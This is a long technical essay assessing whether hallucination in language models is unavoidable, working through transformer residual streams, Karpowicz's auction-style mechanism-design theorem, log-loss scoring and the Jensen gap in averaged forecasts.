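# Whether hallucination in language models follows from how they combine information

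## How a language model combines information, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers are nearly always fluent, but they sometimes include a name, date or title that looks right and isn't. Researchers call such output a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, along with a year and a university, and none got the title or the year right.

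Attempts to prove that hallucination is unavoidable usually start from limits on what a program can compute or on what a model can learn from its training data. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) starts instead from how a model combines information, and treats the parts of the model as bidders in an auction. When the bidders contest a fact they all hold, no rule for combining their bids can meet four reasonable requirements at once. How much a result like this explains about real models depends on what its author means by "combining", "hallucination" and "unavoidable", which people in the field use in different ways.

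### From text to probabilities

Before a model can process text, a small program cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, in advance. The model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. The program may not cut words where a reader would. A model may receive DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K, which helps explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the word contains.

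Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result.

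The program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities always add up to 1, even when the model has little relevant information. Softmax has no separate outcome for ignorance, so "I don't know" is generated like any other string of tokens. It appears only if its tokens score well enough against those of a confident guess.

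### The running sum

A type of network called a transformer computes the logits. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in A.X K2) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. An attention head copies information from the positions of other tokens to the current one, giving some positions more weight than others. A feedforward block transforms the vector at a single position. A.X K2 has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, for a total of 3,904 heads.

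Each of these components adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this total into logits. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the logits are a sum of one contribution from each component.

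Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, traced this sum in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads respond to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, Italy and Rome among them. Other heads respond to "country of" and raise countries in general, Spain as well as Italy. Most of these mechanisms cannot produce the answer alone, but together they do, because Italy gains from all of them. With invented round numbers the arithmetic looks like this:

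| Next word | Added for "Colosseum" | Added for "country of" | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Rome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Spain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |

With either column alone, Italy would tie with another word at 0.42. The method is effective but rather crude, because the heads that respond to the subject do so regardless of the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball" considerably, and the other components have to outweigh that increase.

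The shares also aren't separate pieces of evidence, because each component's input depends on what earlier ones wrote. A component in layer 40 takes in the stream that the first 39 layers wrote to, so its contribution may repeat or correct theirs. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons delete what earlier ones had added.

Written out in full, the sum carries an approximation sign. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), which ranks attention heads by their effect on a model's output, gives it in this form:

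final vector ≈ token vector + Σ over layers (attention output + feedforward output)

The formula leaves out normalization. Just before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the final vector, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean keeps the components' contributions additive, but dividing by the standard deviation makes each component's contribution to a logit depend on what all the others have added, because the standard deviation is computed from the whole sum.

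Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed each attention head's output from the final vector of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and recorded how much the correct token's logit changed. They compared this true effect with the usual estimate, which holds the normalization divisor fixed. Across 1,000 passages, the estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. When they retrained the model to run without normalization, the error fell to zero, and the model predicted text almost as well as before.

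Some neurons (the single units inside a feedforward block) work almost entirely through the divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer of several models whose output adds almost nothing to the logits directly through the unembedding. These neurons lengthen the final vector, so the division shrinks every logit. This makes the model less confident but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens. For example, halving logits of 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. These neurons are a problem for any theory of overconfidence that credits each component only with its direct share of the logits, because such a theory would give them almost no credit even though they help set the model's confidence.

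Some newer designs change how the outputs of a model's components are added together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a scheme in which each component receives a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. Many components still shape one output in these models, but it is less accurate to describe their contributions as equal shares.

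### Combining documents and combining components

All of this happens while the model answers, when its weights (the numbers in its matrices) are fixed. The weights come from an earlier round of combining information, called pretraining. An optimization procedure works through an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the text that actually came next. It usually does this by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the collection.

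Training adjusts the same weights for every document. Suppose that seventy documents follow a certain phrase with one date and thirty follow it with another. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the two dates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The weights then hold a blend of information from all the documents, and training doesn't require them to record which document gave which date. This training, which only teaches the model to predict text, produces a base model. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, often aiming to reduce hallucinations.

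Errors can arise in training or when the model answers. If a stranger's birthday appears nowhere in the training documents, the model can't recover it, however its heads and feedforward blocks are arranged. But even when the weights hold the right fact, other components may outweigh the ones that carry it as the model produces an answer. Statistical arguments about learning concern training, while the auction theorem concerns answering. Karpowicz points out that the theorem's conditions could hold even in a model that had learned perfectly.

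### False answers and unsupported answers

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They also mention another common definition, which is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Surveys make a related distinction. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) separates factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (adherence to the input).

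An answer is true when it agrees with the facts, which lie outside the model. It has support when everything in it follows from a specified body of evidence, whether or not that evidence is true. "Hallucination" can mean a fluent statement that is false, or one without support in anything the model was given or trained on. An argument about one kind of hallucination may not apply to the other.

A language model can give a true answer without having support for it, which Karpowicz calls a lucky hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A model that keeps producing dates will eventually give the right one, with no more evidence for it than for the wrong ones.

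The opposite mismatch arises when a model faithfully repeats a source that is wrong. Cossio gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts its source. But if a misprint in the article had changed 2019 to 2016, a careful summary would also give 2016, which would be false even though the article fully supported it. The same thing happens on a much larger scale with training data, since large collections of text contain many errors that base models can reproduce.

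Whether a claim is supported therefore depends on the source it is checked against. The article supports the summary with the wrong year, but the agency's own records do not. Checking support requires only the answer and the evidence, so formal checks of support are possible in some settings where truth cannot be checked.

The main bound in Kalai and colleagues' paper assumes that the training data contain no errors. Under that assumption, every false answer is also unsupported, because a falsehood cannot follow from true statements, so the bound covers both definitions of hallucination. Real training data do contain errors. The researchers expect these to raise error rates, so the bound should still hold as a minimum for false answers. It may not hold for unsupported answers, because a falsehood copied from a bad document has some support in the data.

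Karpowicz's theorem paper uses "hallucination" in another sense, to mean a breach of ideal principles of inference that appears as excess confidence. The combined answer is more certain than the components justify. Such an answer may still be true, and Karpowicz says explicitly that the theorem does not prove the output wrong. Readers who take "hallucination" in its everyday sense will therefore think the theorem proves much more than it does.

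### What "unavoidable" can mean

The word "unavoidable" also has several meanings. In arguments from computability theory, it means that every model fails on some question. In statistical arguments about learning, it means that errors occur at some minimum rate under stated conditions. In arguments about combining components, including the auction theorem, it means that a list of desirable properties cannot all hold at once.

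The computability argument is the most sweeping and probably the least informative. Cossio sets out the version that Xu and colleagues gave in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). It lists all models and all questions, then defines a "ground truth" whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and a refinement shows that each is wrong about infinitely many. The proof is valid, but its ground truth is defined to contradict the models, and it doesn't show that the errors occur on questions anyone would ask or make up a noticeable share of the answers.

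Xu and colleagues' definition also allows exactly one correct answer to each question, so "I don't know" counts as a failure, just as an invented date does. Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as a hallucination, so they can give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their example is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. Both results are correct under their own definitions, since the program never hallucinates in Kalai and colleagues' sense but constantly fails in Xu and colleagues' sense.

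A minimum hallucination rate is more informative about practice, where its conditions hold. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their bound depends on calibration, meaning roughly that statements given probability p are true in a fraction p of cases. Pretraining improves a model's calibration, but later training may worsen it, so the researchers hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

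A conflict between properties involves no rate, and it doesn't determine which property must be given up. Karpowicz gives the example of a question about how talks between two countries ended. The model's weights contain the information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not the outcome. If the model answers that tariffs were cut by 15%, it has made up a result. It could instead report the information it has and say that the outcome is unknown. That answer contains nothing false or unsupported, and Karpowicz's only objection is that it may irritate the user. A theorem that forces a choice among such answers rules out perfection, but it makes hallucination unavoidable only if the designer won't accept answers that may irritate users.

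## The model's components as bidders, and four properties of an ideal answer

Karpowicz takes the requirements for an ideal answer from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with how to make good group decisions when the participants know things that the rule-maker doesn't. Auctions are the standard example, but the field is broader. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), compiled by a committee for that year's economics prize, begins by noting that economic transactions also happen within firms and under many other arrangements.

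### How a payment can make honesty pay

The basic difficulty is private information. The Irish Times, reporting on the 2007 prize, gave the example of two companies negotiating over a service. One could provide it at a profit for $150 but says it needs $200. The other would pay up to $170 but says it will only pay $100. Any price between $150 and $170 would suit both, yet the deal may fall through because each has a reason to misstate the price it would accept.

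A mechanism is a fixed procedure for situations like this. Each participant submits a report, an outcome rule turns the reports into a decision, and a payment rule sets each participant's transfer, which is a charge if positive and a credit if negative. A participant's utility is the value of the decision to that participant minus the transfer.

The right transfers can remove the reason to lie. Suppose Ann and Ben bid for a painting that is worth $100 to Ann and $70 to Ben. The higher bidder wins but pays the other person's bid. If both bid honestly, Ann pays $70 and comes out $30 ahead. Bidding $80 would still get her the painting for $70, and bidding $60 would lose it. Ben could win only by bidding more than $100, and he would then pay $100 for something worth $70 to him. Neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other bids, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not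 what they pay if they do.

Economists call a mechanism incentive-compatible when honest reporting is in each participant's interest. Leonid Hurwicz introduced this idea in 1972, according to *Popular information* on the Nobel Prize website. A later result, the revelation principle, lets researchers consider only mechanisms that ask participants for their private information and make truthful answers optimal, according to *Mechanism design theory* on the same website. If people would follow a devious strategy under a complicated procedure, the designer can replace that procedure with one that takes their honest reports and carries out the strategy for them.

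### Attention heads as bidders

Karpowicz describes a language model's inference (the process of producing an answer) as an "auction of ideas", with the model's components as the participants. The elements of an auction correspond to parts of a model roughly as follows:

| Element | Painting auction | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Ann or Ben | An attention head or other component |
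| Private information | What the painting is worth to the bidder | What the component's trained weights encode |
| Report | A bid | The component's output |
| Outcome rule | The higher bid wins | Softmax, for example |
| Value | The painting's worth to the winner | How well the answer fits the component's knowledge |
| Transfer | The price | An entry for the component's influence on the answer |

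For an attention head, the private information consists of four weight matrices, which determine where the head looks and what it copies from there. Value is harder to pin down. Karpowicz variously describes it as how strongly a component activates for an output and as how much it reduces the model's loss (the penalty for poor predictions that training tries to lower). In symbols, the utility of component i is

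u_i = v_i(r, θ_i) − p_i(s)

where θ_i is the component's knowledge, s is the list of all the components' reports, r is the answer that the outcome rule produces from them, v_i is the value and p_i is the transfer.

### The four properties

Truthfulness means that a component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the other components report:

u_i(honest report, others' reports) ≥ u_i(any other report, others' reports)

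This has to hold for every component, every state of its knowledge and every combination of reports from the other components. A report is honest if it matches what the component encodes, even if that is wrong. If a head's weights encode Sydney as the capital of Australia, its honest report is Sydney.

Karpowicz gives the example of a head that specializes in medicine and can activate either for established treatments only or for speculative ones as well. Its utility is a reward for the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty that grows with the square of its activation. Activating for speculative treatments increases the penalty without making the answer more accurate, so the head's utility is higher if it activates only for established ones. However, the same penalty could also favor a head that underreports the information it has, if weaker activation reduced accuracy only slightly.

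Conservation requires the transfers to sum to zero for every possible set of reports:

Σ_i p_i(s) = 0

Economists call this budget balance. A group making a decision among its own members would like neither to need a subsidy nor to give money to an outsider. Ann and Ben's auction doesn't balance between them, since Ann's $70 goes to the seller. Karpowicz gives the condition a different purpose in a language model, where it is supposed to keep the model from creating knowledge out of nothing.

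Participation requires every component with relevant knowledge to have a utility of at least zero when it reports honestly. At an auction, this means that nobody loses money by bidding truthfully. The current version of the paper makes clear that the property doesn't require all the relevant facts to reach the answer, as its earlier name, "relevant knowledge revelation", suggested. Real attention heads always participate, because each one computes an output for every token. Karpowicz's proof doesn't use this property.

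Optimality requires the mechanism to choose the answer with the highest total value to the components, less the cost of error:

maximize Σ_i v_i(r, θ_i) − J(r, q)

Here q is the question, and J measures the true facts the answer leaves out plus the false claims it makes. Karpowicz calls J the "hallucination cost", but because it includes omissions, J is above zero even for an honest "I don't know". The mechanism can only choose answers in which everything follows from the question or from relevant facts in the model that are labeled as true.

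An earlier version required the answer with the lowest J. Karpowicz explains that this would have invalidated the theorem, because the best answer would then be the same whatever the components reported. They would have no reason to lie, and a mechanism without transfers would satisfy all four properties. The conflict between the properties therefore depends on the components having values of their own, in addition to the accuracy of the answer.

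### Components that share a goal

A model's components may not have such values. Attention heads have no interests, and developers train them together on a single loss. Training changes each head's weights to reduce the whole model's loss, so if the heads can be said to have a goal, they all have the same one. Participants who share a goal usually have no reason to mislead each other, just as two doctors who care only about curing the same patient gain nothing by hiding test results.

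Karpowicz replies that the bidders stand for algorithms, and that the real players are the people who choose the architecture and train the model. This draws on the idea behind the revelation principle, that a procedure can carry out a strategy on a player's behalf. It explains how a component can "choose" a report, since developers make the choice when they train its weights. But it leaves a single developer with a single objective, which removes the conflict of interest that makes transfers necessary. In the painting auction, Ann takes account of Ben's interests because she pays exactly what the painting is worth to him. Joint training adjusts every head toward the whole model's objective without any transfers. Karpowicz's reply would be more convincing for a system in which different owners had each trained a part to promote their own interests.

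The components' knowledge also isn't private in the usual sense, because a developer can read every weight in the model. An auctioneer has no such way to look up what the painting is worth to Ann. Developers often don't understand what the weights mean, but payments that reward honest bids wouldn't help them interpret a head.

Still, a shared goal doesn't guarantee truthfulness as Karpowicz defines it, because honesty has to be a component's best choice even when other components report nonsense. Suppose two components estimate a temperature and the model averages their reports. The true temperature is 20 degrees, but one component always reports 24. If the other honestly reports 20, the average is 22. It serves the shared goal better by reporting 16, which brings the average to 20.

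Something similar seems to happen in real models, as with the head that raised the score of "basketball" on the prompt about Michael Jordan's country. Joint training can produce accurate answers from components that would each be misleading alone. A model can therefore break the truthfulness condition and still give accurate answers.

The theorem's setup also excludes a fully shared goal, because it assumes that a component's value for an answer depends only on that component's own knowledge. Karpowicz admits that this assumption is restrictive. In a transformer, how useful a head's output is depends on what the other components contribute. Raising the score of "Italy" helps a lot if no other component has done so, but may do very little if ten others have.

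Even Karpowicz's example values create little conflict between components. Each component's value depends on how closely the answer matches the truth on the facts that component holds, so every component does best when the answer is complete and accurate. They conflict only if the answer can't include everything, for example when two components hold different facts and there is room for just one. A next token has this limit, so the auction picture fits a single token more naturally than a full reply, which can mention both facts.

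### Looking for the transfers

If components did have separate interests, something in the network would have to serve as money. Karpowicz suggests several candidates, including penalties on activations during training, terms that discourage large weights, the normalization inside attention, and a component's contribution to reward when developers train a model on human feedback. Training penalties don't apply when a finished model answers a question. They also need not sum to zero. The penalty on the medical head can't be negative, so if every head had a similar penalty, the total would be positive unless all the heads were inactive.

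Karpowicz develops attention mass further than the other candidates. Each head divides a total of 1 among the positions it reads from, so giving more attention to one token means giving less to another. This total is conserved only within each head, so one head's attention takes nothing away from another's, which is a problem if the heads are the bidders. Karpowicz recognizes this and notes that routing in a mixture-of-experts model is a more natural fit. In these models, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, so choosing one block can mean leaving out another.

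The scales also differ, since redistributing attention among H heads can move at most 2H units in total, while the transfers needed for truthfulness can be arbitrarily large. Karpowicz proposes either converting between the two at a fixed rate or treating the transfers as rates of change. The paper presents the link between attention mass and transfers as a proposal, "not an established identity". A researcher can define transfers for a transformer in either way, but the transformer works without them, and its answers need not be affected if the transfers don't balance.

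It's also unclear that making the transfers sum to zero would prevent a model from making things up. Karpowicz illustrates the idea by counting facts. One component has facts A, B and C but reports only A, because the other two are irrelevant. Another reports D and E. A third combines these into an answer containing A, D and E. The transfers are 1 for the first component, 2 for the second and −3 for the third, for a total of zero.

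Whether this account would reveal an invented fact depends on how one calculates the combiner's entry. If the entry reflects the number of facts the combiner receives, the account balances no matter what the answer contains. If it reflects the number of facts in the answer, inventing a fourth fact would change the entry to −4 and leave a total of −1, which would reveal the invention. This test fails when two components both report A. An answer stating only A is fully supported, but the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the account doesn't balance. If the combiner adds an invented fact, the total becomes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the account balances only because the answer contains a fabrication.

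An earlier version of the paper included a proof that conservation keeps an answer within the available knowledge. It set each component's transfer equal to its marginal contribution, meaning the information the answer would lose without that component, plus constants that cancel out. Conservation then requires the marginal contributions to sum to zero, and since they can't be negative in this framework, each must be zero. The answer therefore contains no more information than the question. This would prevent a model from recalling that Canberra is Australia's capital as well as from inventing a different one. The current version replaces this proof with a test of support that doesn't involve the transfers.

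### What the honest answer loses

Karpowicz introduces the trade-off with the question about how the two countries' talks ended, and holds that each of four possible replies sacrifices something. Two of them are the invented tariff cut and the honest partial answer. The third, "I don't have information about the outcome", is truthful but leaves out relevant facts that the model has. The fourth, "I'm not certain about any aspects of these negotiations", expresses doubt even about those facts.

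We can check this with the formal definitions. Suppose one component holds the fact that the talks took place, and another the fact that one side wanted an agreement. With the real outcome and the invented one, that makes four claims, and we can give each a weight of 1. Under Karpowicz's illustrative values, a component starts with the total weight of all the claims, here 4, and loses 1 if the answer omits the component's fact. The error cost is 1 for each true claim the answer omits and 1 for each false claim it makes.

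| Reply | Value to the two components | Error cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the two known facts and says the outcome is unknown | 4 + 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Invents a tariff agreement | 4 + 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Says only that it has no information about the outcome | 3 + 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says it is uncertain about everything | 3 + 3 | 3 | 3 |

The honest partial answer ranks first. The invented one cannot be optimal under the definition, because nothing in the model or the question supports the 15% figure. The last two replies tie because the formula counts only claims about the talks, so it does not distinguish staying silent about a fact from denying any knowledge of it.

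The four properties don't conflict in this simple version of the example, because the partial answer also satisfies the other three without any transfers. Conservation holds because the transfers are all zero and so sum to zero. Participation holds because each component has a utility of 4. Truthfulness holds because each component already has the highest value available, so neither can gain by hiding its fact or reporting something else.

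The partial answer is less satisfying to the user. Karpowicz notes that training objectives and human preferences favor complete stories. That is a reasonable concern about how developers train models, but satisfaction isn't one of the four properties. A developer could add it to the formula. If a reply that feels complete earned 2 extra points, and the developer also dropped the rule against unsupported answers, the invented agreement would beat the partial answer by 8 to 7. The fabrication would then result from what the developer chose to reward.

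The auction theorem also covers a different case. It states that no mechanism can have all four properties when the components' knowledge is contested, which in the simplest model means that they all hold the same relevant fact. The question about the talks is difficult because of a fact that none of them holds.

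## Averaging forecasts that disagree

Karpowicz's second theorem replaces the auction's bids with forecasts. Each component reports a probability for every possible next word, and the model's output is a weighted average of these probabilities. A penalty for poor forecasts replaces the components' values. This setup is closer to ordinary machine learning than the auction is, because developers already train language models with this kind of penalty.

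### Why log loss rewards honesty

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the outcome has occurred. Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is one minus the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If the forecaster reports 70%, the penalty is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the forecaster reports 100%, the penalty is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.3, the lowest possible.

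Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting their real belief. The most important example for language models is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome:

L(π, y) = −ln π_y

If the same forecaster reports a probability q of rain, the expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The expected loss is 0.611 for an honest report of 70%, 0.693 for a report of 50% and 0.765 for a report of 90%. Claiming certainty is now the worst choice, because the loss is infinite if the outcome given zero probability occurs.

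There are infinitely many proper scoring rules. Log loss is the only one that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. It also distinguishes sharply between small probabilities. When an event occurs, the loss is 4.6 if the forecaster gave it a probability of 0.01, and 6.9 if the probability was 0.001. The main alternative, a quadratic rule related to squared error, gives these two forecasts nearly the same score.

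Pretraining minimizes log loss on the next token, so it rewards the model as a whole for honest probabilities. Karpowicz holds that it also promotes honesty in every component. That would follow if training scored each component's forecast separately, but it scores only the final output. The model's loss may therefore be lowest when one component's forecast differs from what it encodes in a way that offsets another's error, as in the earlier example of two components estimating a temperature.

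### An account that doesn't balance

In the theorem, each component does pay for its own forecast. Component h reports a distribution π^(h) and has a positive weight β_h, with the weights summing to 1. The output is the average

Π = Σ_h β_h π^(h)

When a word y occurs, the account charges each component its weighted loss, β_h L(π^(h), y), and credits the average with its own loss, L(Π, y). The account balances if the charges equal the credit. The difference between them is the Jensen gap:

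Γ(y) = Σ_h β_h L(π^(h), y) − L(Π, y)

For log loss, the gap has a simple form. If a_h is the probability that component h gave to the word that occurred, then

Γ(y) = ln(Σ_h β_h a_h) − Σ_h β_h ln a_h

The first term is the logarithm of the weighted arithmetic mean of these probabilities, and the second is the logarithm of their weighted geometric mean. The arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean unless all the probabilities are equal, so the gap is positive whenever two components gave the word different probabilities. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any penalty whose graph curves upward. A straight line between two points on such a graph lies above the curve, so the average of two losses exceeds the loss at the average forecast.

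The table shows the gap for pairs of equally weighted components.

| Probabilities given to the word that occurs | Mean loss | Loss of the average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.605 | 0 |

In the first row, the losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204. The average forecast is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693, so the gap is 0.511. In the last two rows the components agree and the gap is zero, whether their shared forecast is good or bad.

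The gap is zero when the components give the same probability to the word that occurs, even if they disagree about other words. Suppose one component gives Italy 0.5, Rome 0.4 and Spain 0.1, while the other gives Italy 0.5, Rome 0.1 and Spain 0.4. If the next word is "Italy", the gap is zero. If it is "Rome", the gap is 0.223. An earlier version of the theorem required only that two components' forecasts differ, which doesn't guarantee a positive gap under log loss. The current version requires a positive gap at the word that occurs.

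That makes the theorem almost true by definition, since the gap is the amount by which the account fails to balance. Karpowicz limits the result to this way of keeping the account. The entries also differ from the transfers in the auction theorem, because those transfers depend only on what the components report, not on which word occurs.

Other entries for the same forecasts do balance. With two components, we could define each one's entry as its own loss minus the other's. In the first row of the table, the second component's entry would be about 2.2 and the first's about −2.2. The entries sum to zero for any word and any pair of forecasts. Each component still gets its lowest expected entry by reporting its actual forecast, because it can't affect the other's loss. The model's output is still the same average, so the imbalance in Karpowicz's account comes from the choice of entries and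 doesn't reveal a defect in the answer.

### The gap as a benefit

Karpowicz describes the gap as excess confidence that comes from the mathematics of combining forecasts rather than from evidence. The averaged forecast does have a lower loss than its components have on average, but a lower loss means a better forecast of what happened. Researchers who study combined forecasts have long treated this reduction in loss as the main reason to combine them.

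The classic result concerns squared error. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) restate a formula that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, known as the ambiguity decomposition:

error of the average = average error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees and two forecasts are 18 and 24. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. Each forecast is 3 degrees from their average of 21, so the last term is 9. The average has a squared error of 10 − 9 = 1. The last term measures disagreement, as Karpowicz's gap does, and here it equals the squared error that averaging removes.

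The formula doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best forecast. Forecasts of 22 and 26 average to 24, which is closer to the truth than 26 but further than 22. Similarly, in the first row of the table, the average's loss of 0.693 is much lower than 2.303 but much higher than 0.105. Averaging protects a forecaster who doesn't know which component to trust. Wood and colleagues warn against simply maximizing disagreement, because components can disagree more by becoming less accurate.

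Wood and colleagues point out that people often cite the 1994 formula too broadly, since it applies only to squared error and a plain average. With log loss, averaging probabilities still never gives a higher loss than the individual forecasts' mean loss, but the size of the benefit depends on the outcome. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, a meteorologist has three equally trusted weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, which average to 35%. The average's log loss is 0.299 below the models' mean loss if the hurricane hits and 0.102 below it if the hurricane misses.

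Neyman and Roughgarden study nearly the same calculation as Karpowicz's theorem, but with rewards instead of losses. A forecaster hires several experts, pays each one their weighted score and collects the score of the combined forecast. The difference is the Jensen gap, which they interpret as the forecaster's profit, or as the improvement over picking an expert at random. They also show how to make this profit the same whatever happens. For the quadratic rule, the forecaster averages the probabilities. For log loss, the forecaster takes their geometric mean and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the hurricane example, this gives a forecast of about 31% and a profit of 0.166 whichever outcome occurs.

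Two papers interpret the same number in opposite ways. Interpreting it as a profit is clearly justified, because anyone who uses the combined forecast will have a lower loss than they could expect from picking one of the component forecasts at random. To interpret it as excess confidence, one must also show that the average is more confident than the evidence warrants.

### Averages are usually too cautious

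A weighted average can't give a word a higher probability than every component does. In the example with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, each component is fairly confident, but they favor different words. If there are only two possible words, the average gives each a probability of 0.5, the most uncertain forecast possible. Yet the gap is 0.511, the largest in the table. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorem doesn't prove that the combined forecast is more confident than every component.

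Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. Its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1, which makes the average less confident than it should be.

For example, suppose it rains on half of all days. Ben knows only this, so he reports 50% every day. Ann has a good instrument and always reports either 90% or 10%. It rains on 90% of the days when she reports 90% and on 10% of the days when she reports 10%, so both forecasters are calibrated. When Ann reports 90%, their average is 70%, but it rains on 90% of those days, so the average is underconfident. The Jensen gap is positive whether it rains or not.

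The problem remains even if Ben has an equally good instrument. If the two instruments make independent errors, it rains on about 99% of the days when both Ann and Ben report 90%, because two separate pieces of evidence indicate rain. Their average is still 90%. An earlier version of Karpowicz's paper used an equal average as the standard for justified confidence, arguing that anything higher would require information the components hadn't provided. But here the two reports together provide enough information to justify 99%.

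The same problem affects forecasts of quantities. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) works through a case with three interchangeable forecasters. Their averaged distribution has an expected variance of about 4.2, while the expected squared error of its central forecast is about 2.8. These two numbers would match for a calibrated forecast, so the averaged distribution is too wide. Averaging the forecasters' quantiles instead reduces the expected variance to 3.5, which is still too high.

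An average of overconfident forecasts can also be overconfident, but averaging often still helps. Stephen Hora showed this in 2004, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Suppose Ann and Ben each put the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%, but their instruments point the right way only 70% of the time, so each is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, it rains on about 84% of the days when both report 90%, so the average is overconfident by only about 6 points. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is exactly right.

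In this example, the average is overconfident only on days when Ann and Ben agree, and the Jensen gap is zero on those days. On days when they disagree, the gap is 0.511 and the average is calibrated, so someone who used the gap to look for overconfidence would pick the wrong days. If both instruments always made the same mistakes, the average would keep all of the original overconfidence and the gap would always be zero.

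Karpowicz cites Ranjan and Gneiting's result as a mirror image of the theorem, and concludes that the gap "measures disagreement about the realized outcome, not hallucination as such". For example, if two components both give "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.05, the gap is zero, yet the model will probably give the wrong answer. If the components disagree about Canberra and the model happens to choose it, the answer is correct and the gap is positive.

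During training, the "realized outcome" is whichever word comes next in a document, and the document may be wrong. When a model answers a new question, there is no such word to compare with its forecast. A developer could calculate the gap for each candidate word, but would need to know the right answer to tell which gap applies.

### Which systems average probabilities

Averaging probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling, is common outside language models. Central banks and other forecasters increasingly combine several models to produce their published probabilities, and most applications still use linear pooling, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). Weather forecasters use it too. The weights usually come from past forecasts and outcomes, though some forecasters weight two sources equally, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event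 outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains. Machine-learning classifiers are typically combined by averaging their probabilities or by majority vote.

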